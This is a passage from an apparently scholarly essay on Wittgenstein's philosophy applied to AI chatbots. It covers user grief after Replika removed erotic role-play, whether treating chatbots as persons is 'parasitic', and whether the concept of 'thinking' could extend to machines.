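Some users seem to have found such resources. In 2023 the company behind the companion app Replika temporarily removed erotic role-play from its chatbots. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes research which found that the share of users' Reddit posts that were negative then rose and stayed higher for close to a month, and that users who felt their chatbot's identity had changed reported more mourning and worse mental health.

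Williams discussed grief of this kind in 2025 and concluded, as Beran reports, that relating to a chatbot as a person is only a "parasitic" case of the attitude towards a soul. People's responses to the chatbot depend on responses they learnt with one another. Wittgenstein says something similar about pity for dolls, which makes sense only because we pity people. Voinea, Register and colleagues argue that people who talk to chatbots are engaging with fictional characters. This comparison also fits, since readers cry over a character's death without believing that anyone has died.

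Readers don't expect the heroine of a novel to answer them, though, and users who ask a chatbot for advice may act on its reply. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) are more worried than Voinea and her colleagues. They think that people often behave towards chatbots much as they do towards moral agents, that companies seem to design chatbots to bring this about, and that users may violate their own self-respect by behaving this way.

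The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *What Should We Do About Chatbots?* says that the natural responses that make up our idea of a human being create no fellowship with artificial entities, however well these produce words or imitate faces. It places animals half in and half out of the fellowship. This exception weakens the claim that the matter is obvious, since people have changed their minds about animals. Mollema (2024) quotes a remark from section 284 of the *Investigations*, where Wittgenstein says that all our reactions to the living differ from our reactions to the dead. If someone objects that this difference can't come merely from how living things move, he suggests that it is a case of the transition "from quantity to quality". On that view, enough small likenesses could completely change how we respond, though Wittgenstein was writing about movement, and a chatbot doesn't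 move.

### Could the concept of thinking be extended?

Turing predicted that people would come to speak of machines as thinking without expecting to be contradicted, and several of Wittgenstein's readers believe that a lasting change in how people respond would make such talk correct. According to Penco, Otto Neumaier suggested in 1986 that our dealings with robots could make them part of our form of life. Neumaier relied on a remark in which Wittgenstein imagines a language-game where someone produces information automatically and others treat it "quite as they treat non-automatic information".

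Even if Williams is right about people's responses today, this change is possible, because a use of a word that begins as parasitic can stop being so. For example, most people now learn the word "computer" from the machines and have never heard of the clerks it once referred to. The new use lasted because the machines took over the clerks' work, and the machines' results went into the same tables and accounts.

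We can easily imagine a similar change in part of our use of "think". People already ask a chatbot what it thinks is wrong with a plan, argue with the answer and alter the plan. If this continued for generations, children might learn "think" from chatbots and parents alike, and it would be hard to say that the word's use for one depended on its use for the other. Other practices involving the word might not change. We blame people for what they were thinking, thank them for thinking of us and sit up with them when they can't stop thinking about a death. Companies could design chatbots to invite these responses too, but responses that end when users learn how the company produced them would give little support to a new concept.

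The change could also affect how we describe one another. According to Beran's summary, a 2026 article by Paul Standish considers how calling artificial systems intelligent may neglect the part feeling plays in thought and change what "thinking" means even for human beings. A teacher who had learnt the word mainly from chatbots might see a girl sitting silently, unable to find the right words for a letter to a bereaved friend, and say she hadn't started thinking yet.
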